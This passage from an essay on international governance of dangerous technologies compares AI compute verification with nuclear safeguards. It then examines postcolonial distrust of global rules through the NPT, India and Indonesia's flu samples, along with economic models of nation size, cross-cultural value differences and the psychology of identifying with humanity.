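| Peaceful and military uses | Differ in how far a plant enriches uranium | Often the same model |
| Who owns it | Governments and closely regulated companies | Mostly private companies, many with military customers |
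| How fast the danger line moves | Hardly at all | Less computing power is needed every year |

Very few factories can make the most advanced AI chips, and the largest data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city. A global authority could probably keep track of most new chips if the countries that make them cooperated. It would have more trouble tracking chips that companies had already sold.

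Counting chips does not show what they are being used for. Patell and Guest argue that a rival would need to know both that the AI systems it has heard of are safe and that there are no others. Methods for checking that a system is safe are still at an early stage, and developers can cheaply retrain a model to remove its safeguards after an inspection. Checking that there are no other systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. Trained models are also much harder to account for than enriched uranium, because they are files that a thief can copy. A company that has published a model for anybody to download, as Chinese companies often do, cannot get it back.

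Closer inspection would expose more secrets, the same trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. An inspector who could see how a company trained its best model would know what its competitors most want to learn. Engineers are working on chips that could report whether their owner had kept to a limit without revealing anything else. Such chips would ease the trade-off considerably, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years.

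The IAEA already inspects privately owned nuclear plants, and chemical companies accept inspectors too, so private ownership is a smaller obstacle to inspecting AI companies than it looks. The harder problem is that rival states may not believe a company is separate from its government. The American military has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million, and Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google's DeepMind as part of American state power. China would therefore see inspections of American companies as arms control, and would expect inspections of its own companies to help the American military.

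AI differs from nuclear technology most in how fast it changes. The IAEA bases its safeguards on the amount of material that could make a bomb, and its figure for plutonium, 8 kilograms, has stayed the same for decades. For AI, the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁴ calculations when a treaty was signed would need only an eighth as many two years later, so a fixed limit on computing power would soon permit systems it was meant to ban. This is why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to ban some research as well, although inspectors would find it much harder to monitor what scientists write and discuss than to count chips.

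If the authority could instead lower the limit itself, governments would have to accept future restrictions without knowing how strict they would be or which country would be ahead when they took effect. The states that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 at least knew what they were giving up, and by then the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Trump believes that the United States is well ahead of China in AI, so to Washington the present looks more like 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

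## Former colonies and the fear of unequal rules

Most countries have neither nuclear weapons nor a leading AI company, so they would give up little today under international limits on those technologies. Many of their governments are still wary of a global body because they expect stronger states to write its rules and exempt themselves, an expectation that in former colonies comes from experience.

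### Why weak states value sovereignty

The Pacific island of Nauru was under international supervision for most of the half-century before 1968. After the First World War, the League of Nations entrusted it to Australia, New Zealand and Britain, which were supposed to govern for the islanders' benefit. In practice Australia ran the island and mined its phosphate over local opposition, and the mining ruined much of the land. Nauru became independent in 1968 and sued Australia at the International Court of Justice in 1989. The court hears disputes only between states, so the islanders could not have brought the case without sovereignty. Australia settled in 1993 for A$107 million.

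In *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law*, the legal scholar Antony Anghie recalls working on Nauru's claim as a research assistant. He found that international law had legitimised colonial exploitation and developed ways to block claims for compensation. Anghie argues that European lawyers shaped the idea of sovereignty through their dealings with the peoples their governments wanted to rule. The usual account is that European states worked it out among themselves in 1648 and later extended it to everyone else.

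Anghie's earliest example, in *The Evolution of International Law*, is the sixteenth-century Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria. Vitoria held that the native peoples of the Americas were rational, so natural law applied to them as it did to Spaniards. He argued that natural law gave everyone a right to travel and trade, so keeping Spaniards out was an act of war, and Spain could lawfully conquer those who tried. In practice this right helped only the Spanish, because the native peoples were not crossing the ocean.

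Nineteenth-century lawyers held that a state was bound only by rules it had accepted, but they classed most non-European societies as uncivilised and denied them statehood. Such a society had no legal means of objecting to conquest, although the same lawyers considered its chiefs competent to sign treaties giving their land away. The League of Nations later supervised territories like Nauru closely but did not interfere in the internal affairs of Western states. A government that remembers this has reason to ask whether international inspectors will visit powerful states' laboratories as well as its own.

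After independence, the former colonies used their majority in the UN General Assembly to support rules against conquest and intervention. They had less success changing economic law. Western governments said they were not bound by new rules they had not accepted, but insisted that the old rules bound the new states, which had played no part in making them.

Anghie's history explains why former colonies distrust international rules, but it doesn't show whether a particular new rule would be unfair. Sovereignty came out of the same colonial history, yet Nauru used sovereignty to its advantage. Anghie also rejects the suggestion that poorer countries should give up on international law, because that would leave the powerful to shape it alone.

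Many anticolonial leaders wanted more international authority. *Worldmaking after Empire* (Getachew, 2019) studies seven Black thinkers and politicians from Africa, the Caribbean and the United States, including Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana and Julius Nyerere of Tanzania. They saw independence as only a first step, because a new state could not govern itself freely while richer countries controlled its trade and finance. They sought a right to self-determination at the UN, federations of former colonies in Africa and the West Indies, and a New International Economic Order that would redistribute wealth and give poor states more say. They objected to hierarchy between states, including the hierarchy they had seen within international institutions. Ethiopia and Liberia had joined the League of Nations with heavier duties and fewer rights than other members, and membership did not protect Ethiopia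 when Italy invaded in 1935.

Getachew's evidence shows that former colonies often object to unequal terms rather than to global institutions as such. But equal terms did not always persuade them either. When Nkrumah and Eric Williams of Trinidad proposed strong federal governments among former colonies, other leaders preferred looser cooperation that left each state intact. Western governments rejected the economic programme in the 1970s. By Getachew's account, the larger ambition eventually shrank to a minimal defence of the state.

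### The nuclear treaty and India's refusal

Under the NPT, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. Every other member must do without nuclear weapons. China qualified because it had first tested in 1964, but India had not tested a device by the cutoff and could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

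In 1965, India and seven other non-aligned countries asked for a balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states and for a step towards disarmament. The General Assembly endorsed both principles. The final Non-Proliferation Treaty included a promise to negotiate on disarmament in good faith, a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a review after five years. The United States and Britain also offered to open some of their civilian plants to inspectors. According to *NPT@50*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, the Assembly approved the text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, including India's.

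India publicly called the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) discriminatory. Two secret papers from April 1968 show what Indian officials thought of that argument. One was by the ambassador Azim Husain, who had denounced the American position on peaceful nuclear explosions as "atomic apartheid". In *NPT and Security Assurances*, Husain (1968) reviewed India's four objections to the treaty and found most of them weak or inconvenient.

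| India's public objection | Husain's private advice |
|---|---|
| The treaty lets the nuclear powers build more weapons | Keep using the argument, but know that it is "purely tactical" |
| It has no real link to disarmament | Pressure on the nuclear powers is justified, but say that any improvement falls short |
| It hampers peaceful uses, including explosions for engineering | India's distinction between peaceful and military explosions is "scientifically untenable" |
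| It imposes inspections only on states without the bomb | Mention this lightly, since pressing it would embarrass the Soviet Union |

Husain also advised against dwelling on the threat from China, because if that looked like India's main reason, the nuclear powers might remove it by offering better protection. The prime minister's secretary, P. N. Haksar, then wrote the orders for India's delegate. In *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1968), he told the delegate to vote for any popular amendment on disarmament and then explain that it did not go far enough, which he considered "safe to predict."

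So no amendment then under discussion would have brought India in. India's grievance was still partly genuine. Haksar complained of unequal inspections in a paper meant only for his own government, and India had good reason to worry about a treaty that recognised a hostile neighbour's bomb but forbade India from building one.

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and openly tested weapons in 1998. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology exempted India from their rule against supplying states that refused full inspections. India agreed to place its civilian reactors under inspection but kept its military plants closed to inspectors and stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A year later an Indian envoy still told President Obama that the treaty's norms were "discriminatory" and conflicted with India's sovereignty, according to World Politics Review's *India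 Feels the NPT Heat*. The deal also annoyed countries that had given up nuclear weapons partly to get the trade that India now received while keeping its own.

Other governments joined the NPT on its unequal terms. The four states that voted against it in 1968, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia, had all joined by 2002, although the nuclear powers had not disarmed. In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent in return for further promises, including a nuclear test ban that has never come into force. The NPT now has about 190 members, which shows that states will accept unequal rules if they gain enough from them. Most of these states did not want the bomb themselves and wanted their neighbours to go without it. The inequality has done more damage since they joined, because it makes non-nuclear members reluctant to accept tighter inspections while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals.

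### Bird flu and the pandemic annex

Indonesia had more leverage over a global institution than most countries do, because it had flu virus samples that the rest of the world needed. By the end of 2007 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than 90 people there, more than in any other country. For decades, governments had sent flu samples free to a laboratory network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), which passed suitable viruses to vaccine makers. Indonesia learned that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians would probably be unable to afford or obtain in a pandemic. Around the start of 2007 it stopped sending samples, and for the next few years it shared them only occasionally.

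Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, claimed sovereignty over viruses found in the country. She wanted a say in how others used them and a share of the resulting vaccines. Scientists abroad objected that they could not tell whether the virus was becoming more contagious or whether their test vaccines still matched it, so Indonesia's protest put everyone, including Indonesians, at risk.

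Indonesia's refusal to share flu samples led to a better bargain. In 2011 WHO's members adopted a framework for flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. Governments promised to share samples quickly, and companies that used the network would help pay for it. Vaccine makers that received samples would sign contracts with WHO, typically reserving a tenth of their output in a pandemic as donations or at affordable prices. Indonesia supported the framework and takes part in the network today. It may have helped that Supari, the health minister behind the refusal, had left office in 2009, but this is still the clearest case of fairer terms persuading a reluctant state to rejoin. The contracts have not yet been tested in a severe flu pandemic, when the governments of vaccine-making countries would be under heavy pressure to keep every dose at home.

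During the Covid-19 pandemic, rich countries bought most of the early vaccines, and no similar contracts covered coronaviruses. Poorer countries therefore wanted the 2011 bargain extended to other diseases. The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted on 20 May 2025, does this in principle. Participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20 per cent of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests, at least half as a donation. But governments left the details to an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, which they must finish before any country can sign the agreement.

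The negotiating countries missed their deadline in May 2026 and gave themselves another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, compares the two main proposals, from a group of African countries and the European Union. Both include laboratories coordinated by WHO and binding contracts. They disagree about who should hold samples and genetic sequences, on what conditions others may use them, and when a user starts to owe something in return. In December 2025, more than 80 countries, many of them African, had submitted draft contracts. They want the annex to include standard terms, rather than set minimum requirements and let WHO negotiate with each company afterwards.

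The dispute over sequences is about bargaining power. In 2007 a vaccine maker needed a physical sample of the virus from Indonesia. Now it can start work from a genetic sequence posted online, as several companies did with Covid-19 in January 2020. If anyone can download the sequence anonymously, the country that found the virus has nothing left to bargain with. But every registration step or contract may slow scientists in the first days of an outbreak, when speed matters most.

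A round of talks in September 2026 ended without consensus, although delegates saw the two sides moving closer (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, Third World Network, 2026). Negotiators had not yet decided whether the annex would cover flu viruses. In November, Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who had co-chaired the original negotiations, joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). The next round ended on 13 November with the annex unfinished. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Poorer countries have so far won a promise of fairer terms, but no one is yet part of a working system.

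### Who would set the pace of AI

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, raised the same worry about AI at the UN Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026. He took calls to slow AI development seriously and wanted human control at every stage, but he warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". If a few countries set the speed and restricted everyone else, he argued, a safety agenda could become "a strategy of technological exclusion" (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026). He wanted decisions to be made in UN forums open to every state.

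His concern applies to some actual proposals. A permanent limit on computing power would work like the NPT's cut-off date if countries that had already trained powerful systems could keep them. Under Trager and colleagues' certification scheme, the many poor countries with no AI regulator could lose access to specialised chips.

Other governments asked for different things at the UN that week, according to the speeches collected in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). Barbados and South Africa wanted to help write the rules. Bangladesh wanted technology transfer and affordable access, and the Democratic Republic of Congo backed a proposed fund to build poorer countries' capacity. Nigeria's vice-president refused "to surrender our technological future to paranoia". India defended each nation's right to develop its own models. An institution with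 a seat for every country might satisfy Barbados, but India's position would make it hard for any institution to forbid a model.

Governments have granted very little of this. Every UN member has a seat at the non-binding Global Dialogue, but the capacity fund is still a proposal. At Dar's own Security Council meeting, the United States again rejected international controls on AI, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Pakistan has meanwhile become a founding member of the AI organisation that China launched in July, so an offer of inclusion may already have influenced which organisation a country joins. Such offers have not led any country to accept limits on AI, because nobody has offered poorer states access in return for a binding agreement. Congo and South Africa mentioned their minerals, which could give them some leverage,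 but few countries have anything that AI companies need as badly as vaccine makers once needed Indonesia's virus.

### When fairness is an excuse

Governments also use the language of equality to protect themselves from scrutiny. A ruler who calls an inspector a colonialist may be defending the country's independence or hiding abuses. Anghie accepts that postcolonial states have committed brutalities of their own, mainly against women, minorities, peasants and the poor, and that some of their people sought protection in international human rights law. The legal scholar Modirzadeh criticises Anghie's wider school of thought for its ambivalence about the Third World state.

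India's secret papers are unusually good evidence of this tactic because they record a plan, made before anyone had offered concessions, to call any concession inadequate. *India and the NPT* (Weiss, 2009) describes a long-running policy of building nuclear weapons while condemning the treaty as discriminatory and calling for disarmament. Supari's motives were also mixed. She said, without good evidence, that the United States might want the samples for biological weapons, and the quarrel made her popular at home.

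Outsiders rarely see a government's secret papers, but they can see how it responds when offered better terms. Indonesia joined a fairer system, while India accepted a generous exemption but stayed outside the treaty. This is an imperfect test of motives, because a government may reject an improvement that really is too small.

India's complaint that the NPT exempts five countries from the inspections it requires of all other members is accurate, whatever India's motives. When strong states exempt themselves, they give every government with something to hide a respectable reason to refuse inspections. If the nuclear powers accepted the same inspections, that reason would disappear, and nobody would need to prove what such a government really wanted. But the nuclear powers still want to protect the military secrets that made them resist inspections in the first place.

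## Differences of values and the cost of one rule for all

Holding strong and weak states to the same inspections would answer the charge of double standards, but one rule can still suit some countries much better than others. A worldwide duty to monitor citizens for signs of bioterrorism would change far more in a country whose voters value their privacy than in one whose government already watches everyone. Economists have modelled how much disagreement of this kind can exist under a single government before its people would be better off under separate ones.

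### The model of Alesina and Spolaore

The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore set out the standard version of this argument in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997). In their model, each country provides a public good, such as a legal system, that all its citizens share whether they like it or not. A larger country divides the cost among more taxpayers, but its policy is further from what many of them want.

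Picture the world's population spread evenly along a line of length 1, on which people who live far apart also want different things. Each country is a stretch of the line with its government in the middle, and it pays a fixed cost k however many citizens it has. Citizens lose more the further they are from the government. The loss is their distance multiplied by ga, where g is the value of the public good and a is how quickly that value falls with distance. In a country of size s, the average distance is s/4, so the average burden per person is

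(ga)s/4 + k/s

The first part grows with the size of the country and the second shrinks. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at

s = 2√(k/ga)

If ga is 1 and k is 0.04, the best size is 0.4. If k is 0.25, the best size is 1, which means one government for the whole world.

| Number of equal countries | Average loss from disagreement | Total burden if k = 0.04 | Total burden if k = 0.25 |
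|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.290 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.205 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.203 | 0.833 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.250 | 1.300 |

With the cheaper public good, three countries do slightly better than two, because the line does not divide evenly into stretches of 0.4. If people minded disagreement four times as much, the best size would halve, and two countries would be best even with the expensive good.

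Voters may also break up a union that is worth keeping. Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, gives an example with three equal regions: North, Centre and South. Each person pays 9 for government if the regions are independent and 3 if they unite. The union adopts the Centre's policy, because a majority prefers it to either extreme, and each person in the North and South is dissatisfied by an amount equivalent to losing 7.5. Uniting saves them only 6, so the North and South, with two-thirds of the voters, choose independence. Yet for every three people, one from each region, the union saves 18 in total and causes dissatisfaction equivalent to only 15.

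The Centre could keep the North and South in the union by compensating them for their dissatisfaction. If each of its citizens gave up 5, and each person in the North and South received 2.5, everyone would gain 1 from the union. Spolaore finds such payments are rare. Dissatisfaction is hard to measure, and once the North has joined, the Centre can stop paying, since taxes are easier to change than borders. Italy made its promises to its German-speaking province of Bolzano more believable with a 1971 treaty that let the International Court of Justice settle disputes with Austria, but a world state would have no other country to sign such a treaty with.

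War pushes countries to be larger. Alesina and Spolaore's later model, in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations* (2000), assumes that people from different countries sometimes come into conflict and that the better-armed side gets more of whatever is at stake. Without a risk of conflict, and with the cheaper public good, voters choose countries of about 0.28, smaller than the best size. If the probability of conflict multiplied by the stakes is 0.5, they choose 0.4. Larger countries also spend less per person on defence, and a single world country would spend nothing. This is Einstein's case for a world government in economic terms, but it assumes that citizens of the same country never fight each other, and Einstein expected that they might.

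### What to centralise, and what the model omits

On this reasoning, a global body suits tasks that are expensive to do separately and cause little disagreement. Looking for asteroids is a good candidate, because one set of telescopes can serve every country and all of them want to avoid an impact. The surveillance in Bostrom's pandemic case is a poor candidate. Many tasks have some parts that governments agree on and others that they don't. Most governments would like AI systems to refuse to help terrorists make a virus, but they disagree about what those systems may say about politics. A body that regulated both would have more trouble recruiting members than one that regulated only the first.

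Alesina, Angeloni and Etro, in *International Unions*, reach a similar conclusion about groups of countries whose policies affect one another. If a union can vote to take on any task, its median member will have it take on all of them. Countries with less typical preferences foresee this and stay out. If members instead commit beforehand to centralising only the policies with the strongest cross-border effects, the union will be at least as large, and most members will prefer it. If governments suspect that a global body's narrow remit will grow, that is therefore a reason to list its powers in the treaty and make the list hard to change. Such a list, however, may not cover the next dangerous technology.

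One compromise is a worldwide minimum standard that leaves each country free to do more. Alesina and colleagues find that the countries that want the most done may oppose it, because the others can then vote for a lower minimum and leave them to make up the difference.

These models leave out two features of existential risks. One strengthens the case for a global body, and the other gives states a reason to stay out of it. First, in the 1997 model, a country does not suffer from its neighbour's bad policy, so the only gain from a larger unit is cheaper government. That gain would be small for many of the tasks a global body might do. The IAEA's regular budget, for instance, is only around €400 million a year. But one country's carelessness with pathogens can kill people everywhere, which is a better argument for common rules than saving money. Second, in both models only members benefit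 from the union. A body that prevented pandemics would also protect outsiders, so the free-rider problem Barrett describes would return.

Spolaore adds other qualifications. Rulers, not voters, have drawn most borders, and a dictator who can ignore his subjects' wishes prefers a country that is too large for their good. Democracy therefore tends to produce more and smaller states. So does free trade, because a small country can prosper if it can sell to the whole world. The UN had 51 members when it began and now has 193. Preferences also change. Religion once helped decide the borders in the Low Countries, but the main division there today is between Dutch and French speakers. If a common institution gradually made its members more alike, the loss from disagreement would be smaller than it seemed when they joined.

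### How far values differ

Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) provide the measure of distance that the model needs in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*. They took a statistic that biologists use to compare the genes of two populations and applied it to the World Values Survey, treating each question as a gene and each answer as a variant of it. Their data came from 170,247 people in 80 countries, surveyed between 2005 and 2014. The index is the share of the variation in answers that lies between two countries rather than within them. It is 0 if both populations give the same mix of answers, and 1 if everyone in one says yes and everyone in the other says no. If a third of one population and two-thirds of the other say yes, it is 0.11.

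| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Singapore | 0.038 | 0.124 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| Russia | 0.085 | 0.089 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.106 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Pakistan | 0.178 | 0.240 |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

The United States and China are 0.150 apart. A single yes-or-no question would give that figure if about 31 per cent of one population and 69 per cent of the other agreed. Even for the United States and Egypt, roughly three-quarters of the variation is within each country rather than between them.

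Distance in values is a poor guide to which governments work together. Pakistan's values are further from China's than American values are, yet Pakistan helped to found China's AI organisation. People with diverse values can also share a government. India has a single government, although the average distance between its regions is 0.11, almost the same as between the United States and Japan. The average is 0.09 between regions of the European Union, 0.05 within China and 0.01 within the United States.

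Muthukrishna and colleagues merged "strongly agree" with "agree" in their index because people in some cultures avoid extreme answers. The index can therefore show that two populations hold opposite views, but not how strongly either would mind living under the other's rules, which the parameter *a* represents in the model.

*Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart* points out that values in different countries have moved apart since the 1980s, despite contact between cultures. Between 1981 and 2022 the World Values Survey asked people in 76 countries the same 40 questions, and the countries' answers diverged on 27 of them. When Australians first took part, 39 per cent thought it important for children to learn obedience, compared with 32 per cent of Pakistanis. In the latest surveys the figures were 18 and 49 per cent. The spread between countries on whether homosexuality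 can be justified more than doubled.

Most of the divergence was between rich Western countries and everyone else, and neighbouring countries became more alike, which favours regional institutions over a global one. Among 33 countries surveyed in each of three decades, differences grew between the 1990s and the 2000s but not between the 2000s and the 2010s.

People disagree most sharply about sex, family and death, which a body that licensed laboratories would not have to settle. They want much the same thing on some of the dangers themselves. The economist Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries about climate change, and reported in 2024 that 89 per cent wanted their government to do more. Respondents gave up nothing by saying so, and their answers don't show how much liberty or income they would trade for safety. Still, the answers suggest that countries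 differ less on the questions a body with a narrow remit would decide than the general index implies.

### Whose values count as universal

Some critics object to common rules on principle, no matter how small the measured differences in values are. They argue that the values a global institution calls universal are those of one powerful culture.

While the UN was preparing its Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the American Anthropological Association asked in its *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) how such a declaration could apply to everyone and not just express the values of Western Europeans and Americans. It argued that people develop their personalities through their culture, so respect for individuals requires respect for cultures, and that science has found no way to rank cultures. It also argued that standards are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration based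 on one culture's moral code will apply less well to the rest of humanity. As a historical reason for suspicion, it noted that Europeans had used talk of a civilising mission to justify taking other peoples' land and freedom.

The American Law Institute's *Statement of Essential Human Rights* (1945) was an attempt to meet this objection in advance. A committee "representing principal cultures of the world" wrote it. But an American institution had chosen the committee, and the first five of the Statement's eighteen articles were the freedoms of religion, opinion, speech, assembly and association, which a Western liberal would probably have put first.

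The anthropologists' argument had a serious weakness. If every standard is relative to a culture, so is the standard that cultures deserve respect, and a conquering culture need not accept it. The statement suggested that "underlying cultural values" might be used to restrain governments that oppress their people or conquer others. In 1948 the anthropologist Julian Steward suspected this was a loophole to exclude Germany, and thought it undermined the whole position.

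The profession later changed its position. According to the American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights*, Melville Herskovits wrote the 1947 text in a personal capacity, although it came to stand for something like official policy. In 1999 the association's members voted for a declaration that took the Universal Declaration as its baseline and obliged the association to oppose any society that denied its members the chance to develop their humanity. The 2020 statement keeps part of the earlier concern by saying that no jurisdiction should impose its interpretation of rights on another.

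### "Asian values" and the Global Civilization Initiative

Governments took up the argument as anthropologists were abandoning it. In the Bangkok Declaration of April 1993, Asian states accepted that human rights are universal but said that applying them must take account of national and regional circumstances and of different historical, cultural and religious backgrounds. They stressed sovereignty and non-interference, and opposed making aid conditional on human rights. Leaders such as Lee Kuan Yew, who had governed Singapore for three decades, argued that Asian societies put order and the family before individual freedom.

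About 110 Asian and Pacific campaign groups disagreed. Days before the governments adopted their text, the groups met in the same city and issued their own declaration, welcoming cultural diversity but rejecting it as an excuse for violating rights, including those of women. At the world conference in Vienna that June, governments compromised by acknowledging regional differences but declaring that every state has a duty to protect all human rights, whatever its political or cultural system.

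The Indian economist Amartya Sen gave the best-known reply in a 1997 lecture, *Human Rights and Asian Values*. He argued that Asia, with about 60 per cent of the world's people, is too varied to have one set of values. He also found support for freedom and tolerance in Asia's past. The Indian emperor Ashoka called for religious tolerance in the third century BC, and the Mughal emperor Akbar did so in the 1590s, when the Inquisition was still active in Europe. Confucius advised officials to tell their ruler the truth even if it offended him. Sen added that Western tradition was just as mixed. Aristotle defended freedom but not for women or slaves, and the idea that everyone has equal rights is recent everywhere.

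Sen's historical examples refute the claim that freedom is foreign to Asia, but they don't show how much people there value it now. The survey evidence supports his point about variety. China is closer in values to the United States than to Pakistan, and Singapore, the home of the most prominent defender of Asian values, is closer to the United States than Britain is. These comparisons average over many questions, so they could still hide a difference over authority.

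China's president, Xi Jinping, put forward a newer version, the Global Civilization Initiative, in March 2023. He listed peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom as common values of humanity, but asked governments to respect how different civilisations understand these values and not to impose their own understanding on others. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese proposal for an annual day of dialogue among civilisations. States agreed to it easily because it places no obligations on them.

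Under the Initiative, a government can endorse every common value and still deny outsiders the right to judge how it applies them. This defence would be strong against an international court of human rights but much weaker against an inspector who counts warheads or chips, because counting does not depend on a theory of democracy. A government that cited its civilisation to keep that inspector out would really be relying on sovereignty, which is by most accounts a European doctrine.

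### All under heaven

Some Chinese thinkers, by contrast, draw on their own tradition to argue for a world authority. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, revived the ancient idea of *tianxia*, or "all under heaven", in a 2005 book. He argues that the UN cannot solve the world's problems because nations use it to bargain over their own interests, and that a world institution must start from the interest of the world as a whole.

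Zhao's model is the Zhou dynasty, which came to power in the eleventh century BC. The Zhou were a small people who had to govern many larger ones, so by Zhao's account they could not rely on force and had to offer an order that others would want to join. The main principle of this order was that nothing lies outside it, so no people is permanently foreign or an enemy. Economists usually call a change an improvement if someone gains and nobody loses. Zhao proposes a stricter test for common policies: one party must gain if and only if the others gain too. Policies that met this test would ease the worry about a rival pulling ahead, though they would be very hard to find for something like a lead in AI.

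If Zhao is right, a global body need not be a Western project, and a culture can supply reasons for shared authority as well as against it. His critics doubt both his history and his politics. The Chinese historian Ge Zhaoguang points out that the old order ranked the centre above the periphery and the Chinese above the "barbarians", and that rulers often maintained it by force. The Zhou dynasty had taken power by defeating the Shang in battle. The international relations scholar William Callahan argued in 2008 that Zhao's system would replace Western dominance with a new hierarchy, in which an elite decides what is good for the world and turns outsiders into insiders whether or not they want this.

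Zhao replies that his world institution would belong to everyone, not to China. But he says little about who would make its decisions or how a people that disagreed could refuse them. Governments near China are likely to judge the idea more by China's power than by Zhao's intentions, much as Soviet officials in 1946 expected the United States to control an international atomic authority.

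## Identifying with humanity: how it works and why groups resist it

Zhao's world order would have no outsiders, but people would still have to feel that they belonged to it. They would not need to share all their values to feel this way. Indians, for example, have a strong sense of being one nation even though values differ widely between regions. If enough people felt the same way about humanity, voters might be more willing to pay for the safety of strangers abroad and to accept decisions that went against their own country. Psychologists call identification with a group that contains smaller groups a superordinate identity. In experiments, such an identity can reduce hostility between the smaller groups, but it can also give them something new to fight about.

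### How a wider "we" reduces hostility

In 1971 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues sorted people into groups that had no history or meaning, and the members still favoured their own group. *Superordinate identities and intergroup conflict* (Wenzel, Mummendey and Waldzus, 2007) sets out the usual explanation, which is that people get part of their identity from their groups. They want to think well of themselves, so they look for ways their group is better than others.

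The American psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio reasoned that if a mere label can make people favour their own group, a wider label can lead them to favour outsiders as well. In their common ingroup identity model, a joint task or a new name leads the members of two groups to think of themselves as one group. They then start to like and cooperate with the former outsiders as they already did with their own group.

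In a 1989 experiment, Gaertner and colleagues formed groups of three students and then brought pairs of groups together. In some pairs, members of the two groups alternated seats around one table and chose a single name for all six people. These students showed less favouritism than those whose groups stayed separate, mainly because they thought better of the former outsiders. In Gaertner and Dovidio's account, people don't have to give up the narrower identity and can have a dual one, feeling both French and European, for example.

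### Why a wider identity can backfire

The American psychologist Marilynn Brewer proposed in 1991 that people want both to belong and to stand out. They are most attached to groups that satisfy both wishes, a balance she called optimal distinctiveness. Humanity satisfies the wish to belong but not the wish to stand out, because everyone is a member.

Lieberman (2024) compares building a world community with building a nation, and points out that nation-building worked in countries as large as China and India. This suggests that size alone is not the obstacle. But Indians can compare themselves with Pakistanis or Chinese, while humans have no outside group to compare themselves with. Brewer's theory therefore suggests that most people will feel less attached to humanity than to their nation, though it doesn't imply that they will feel no attachment at all.

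In an experiment published in 2000, Matthew Hornsey and Michael Hogg found that Australian humanities and science students favoured their own side more when researchers stressed only their shared university than when researchers stressed both the university and their field of study. People who feel that someone is trying to take an identity away from them may defend it harder. People in a country that won its independence within living memory could easily hear "we are all human" as an attempt to take away their national identity. Sabet (2021), in *Universal Solidarity and the Particular*, calls this worry legitimate, because appeals to universal solidarity often overlook how much particular identities matter to people's lives.

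Hornsey and Hogg's result suggests letting people keep both identities, which a global body made up of states would do automatically. But Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel argued in 1999 that a dual identity can make matters worse, through a process they called ingroup projection. Members of a wider group judge each other by their idea of its typical or ideal member, and each subgroup tends to base that idea on its own traits. The other subgroup, which had merely seemed different, then seems to fall short of a standard that applies to everyone.

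Wenzel and his co-authors review a series of experiments that found this pattern.

| Groups | Wider group | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology and business students | Students | Each group thought itself more typical than the other group thought it was |
| Riders of choppers and of sport bikes | Bikers | The same disagreement |
| East and West Germans | Germans | Both thought West Germans more typical, but West Germans saw a bigger gap |
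| Germans, compared with Italians or with the British | Europeans | Europeans seemed more orderly after a comparison with Italians, and more easygoing after one with the British |

In another experiment, 48 Germans wrote arguments about how typically European the Germans and the British were. Those who had to argue that Germans were more typical showed more bias against the British than those who argued that both were typical. Projection also affects what people think their group deserves. Among 63 university business students, those who thought their group more typical of business students were more likely to think it deserved its status above students at technical colleges, though the link was moderate.

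Germans who identified strongly with both Germany and Europe projected more than other Germans did, which seems to contradict Gaertner and Dovidio. Wenzel and colleagues suggest that the result depends on whether the larger category contains all of each group. Chemistry students in Jena projected strongly when they compared themselves with biology students as "students of the natural sciences", a category that contains all chemists and all biologists. They did not project significantly when the category was "students of the University of Jena", which contains only some of each. Humanity contains all of every nation, so it resembles the natural sciences category, where projection was strong.

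### Whose picture of the human being counts

Gerhard Reese and colleagues tested projection on humanity in *As high as it gets* (2016). Participants from a developed country thought that people in developed countries were more typical of humanity than those in developing ones. Participants who thought so most strongly were more inclined to see global inequality as legitimate and less willing to act against it, and in later studies they tended to donate less. But identifying with both developed countries and humanity did not predict how typical people thought their own group was, so one part of the theory did not hold for humanity.

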